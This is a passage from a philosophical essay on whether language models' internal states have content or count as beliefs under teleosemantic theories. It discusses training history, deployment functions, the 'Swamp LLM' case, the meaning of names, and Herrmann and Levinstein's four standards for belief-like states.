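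This is a serious problem for particular models, but probably not for the argument in general. Parents correct a child's use of "dog" according to their own beliefs about dogs, and the child still learns a word for dogs. Similarly, if the judges check the facts and mostly get them right, the facts influence their choices and therefore what training selects. How far a model's states have the function of being accurate then depends on what its judges rewarded and how carefully they checked, which may vary by subject within the same model.

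Grindrod has a different objection, which is that pre-training is responsible for most of what makes these models impressive, so he thinks it would be odd if a relatively marginal procedure determined whether they have contentful states. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive and having content are separate matters. A bee's dance has content although the bee can do very little, and a system might do a great deal without having any content. This answer seems right on a teleosemantic theory, because a small change in what counts as success can change what a state is for.

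Wojciech Kryszak, a commenter on the blog post, asks how a language model differs from a controller that keeps an industrial process steady. Engineers tune both until a person is satisfied with the result. One reply is that a judge who rejects a false answer is correcting its failure to match the facts, whereas a thermostat's owner adjusts it only for comfort. But the judge corrects the answer, not the activations behind it. Someone who applies Demski's definition strictly must still show that training kept those activations because they were accurate, and not just because they helped produce good answers in some other way.

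Another commenter, Wolfgang Stegemann, rejects the whole approach because he thinks no causal relation can amount to understanding. But Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that models understand anything. If Stegemann's objection is also about content, it applies equally to brains, so it is an objection to teleosemantics in general.

### Cameras, robots and identical twins

Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think that giving the octopus eyes would be enough. CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, has states for pictures as well as words, but its training rewards only correct matching. They therefore doubt that its states have the function of tracking anything beyond the pictures and captions. SayCan connects a language model to a robot, but its developers didn't adjust the language model according to whether the robot succeeded, so the model's states gained no new functions.

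Some later systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, learn from images, language and records of movement together. Training favours at least some of their states because those states help the robot bring about results in the world. This is closer to the case of the rat that learns a maze. On this view, the states get their content from the history of success and failure, and a robot's body provides that history only if someone uses the body in training.

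Because content depends on a model's history, two models with identical weights can differ in content. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a "Swamp LLM", a model whose random starting weights happen to equal those of a fully trained model. They hold that its states represent nothing until it has some training of its own. They also imagine a model that was only pre-trained but happens to have the same weights as one that was also trained on people's preferences. The states that got their content from preference training in the second model have no content in the first.

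An ordinary copy of a chatbot need not lose its content. The copy has its weights because the original had them, so it presumably shares the original's history, as a printed word shares the history of earlier uses. But since content depends on history, examining the weights of two identical models could not reveal which had states about Poland.

### Functions from present use

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes to ignore a system's training history and look at what people use it for, which the paper calls its deployment function. If a company runs a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is its function, even though its developers first trained it to predict words. The function of a part of the system is then whatever that part does that helps the chatbot answer factual questions.

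The developers needn't know what the parts do. Ancient Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but on the proposed view the minerals still had the function of forming the plates, because doing so contributed to what the Romans wanted. Similarly, a pattern of activations can have the function of carrying information about capitals even if no engineer has noticed it, and it misrepresents if it fails to carry that information.

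The main argument for this view is that it fits what researchers want to know. When they look inside a chatbot, they usually hope to predict or prevent its failures in present use, and what training once rewarded may be irrelevant to that. This is a good reason to use deployment functions in engineering, but they are less suitable for defining belief. If one customer uses a model to answer geography questions and another uses it to write adventure stories, the same pattern could have the function of representing things accurately for the first customer but not for the second. The pattern would also get its meaning from the customers' minds, as a road sign gets its meaning from the people who use it.

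### Meaning without belief

A language model's sentences can be meaningful even if none of its states has content. Grindrod argues that people have been applying the wrong kind of theory to chatbots, since the question is usually whether they use words meaningfully, not what their thoughts are about. He argues that they do use words meaningfully, because linguistic meaning depends on a language that already exists. On Millikan's account, a model that reproduces the words "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" because people have used such words successfully continues the history of those words, whereas an ant that happens to trace the same shapes in the sand does not.

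This would explain why a chatbot's false sentence is false, just as it explains why a liar's is, but it does not attribute beliefs to the chatbot. A teleosemanticist who doubts that training confers functions involving the world can therefore still accept that a chatbot's answers are true or false.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald examine the related view that language models, like libraries, pass on what people have written, and that their output has only derivative meaning. Grindrod notes that they reserve "basic meaning", by stipulation, for words produced by agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. Lederman and Mahowald raise the difficulty that a model can apparently introduce a new name for a new thing. Nobody has used the name before, so its reference can't come from an earlier speaker. One explanation is that the model has beliefs and intentions, which an interpretationist could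 accept if attributing them explains the model's behaviour well.

Teleosemantics offers another explanation, that a new name might have a derived function, as a chameleon's skin color does on a surface that none of its ancestors met. But this works only if the mechanism that produced the name has the function of producing names that fit things, which again depends on what training selected. Grindrod applies Gareth Evans's theory of names and reaches a more limited conclusion, that models can use names meaningfully but can't play the part of the people who keep a name attached to its bearer.

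### From content to belief

Even if some of a model's states are about the world, they may not be beliefs. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare these states to the neurons in the visual cortex that detect edges, which represent edges without knowing anything about them. The states could still be beliefs on Demski's definition, because the comparison suggests that they have the function of being accurate and belong to the system. Someone who also requires beliefs to take part in reasoning or guide action needs further evidence.

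Goldstein and Levinstein think language models clearly have inner representations, but hold that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act. A chatbot would meet this requirement only if its answers were so consistent that the best explanation was that it was pursuing goals. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive.

Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed four standards for calling an inner state of a language model belief-like:

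- Accuracy: the state should generally match the truth on subjects where one would expect the model to be well informed.
- Coherence: the model's states should fit together, so that if one gives a claim a probability of 0.8, its denial gets about 0.2.
- Uniformity: the same kind of state should represent truth across different subjects, such as geography and medicine.
- Use: the state should affect what the model produces.

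None of these standards refers to function or history, so on a functional definition they are evidence of belief and not conditions for it. A malfunctioning belief, like the delusion of the man who thinks someone has replaced his father, may be neither accurate nor used in the normal way. Conversely, a state that tracks what people usually assert could meet all four standards, as long as what people assert is mostly true and consistent. The most informative tests would use popular errors, where the truth differs from what people usually assert. If a state still matched the truth in such cases, and the model relied on it, that would be some evidence that training had favoured it for accuracy about the world.

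It may also be unclear what the believer is. Many current systems combine one or more language models with search, stored notes and programs that act on a computer. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content then belongs to the model, to some part such as a planning module, or to the whole system over time. Suppose such a system records a customer's address in a note, checks it against each new order and corrects it when the customer moves. The note has the function of matching the address, and the system uses it to decide where to send things. If the note is part of the believer, it meets Demski's definition more clearly than any activation does. If only the language model could be the believer, the note is more like a map that the model consults.
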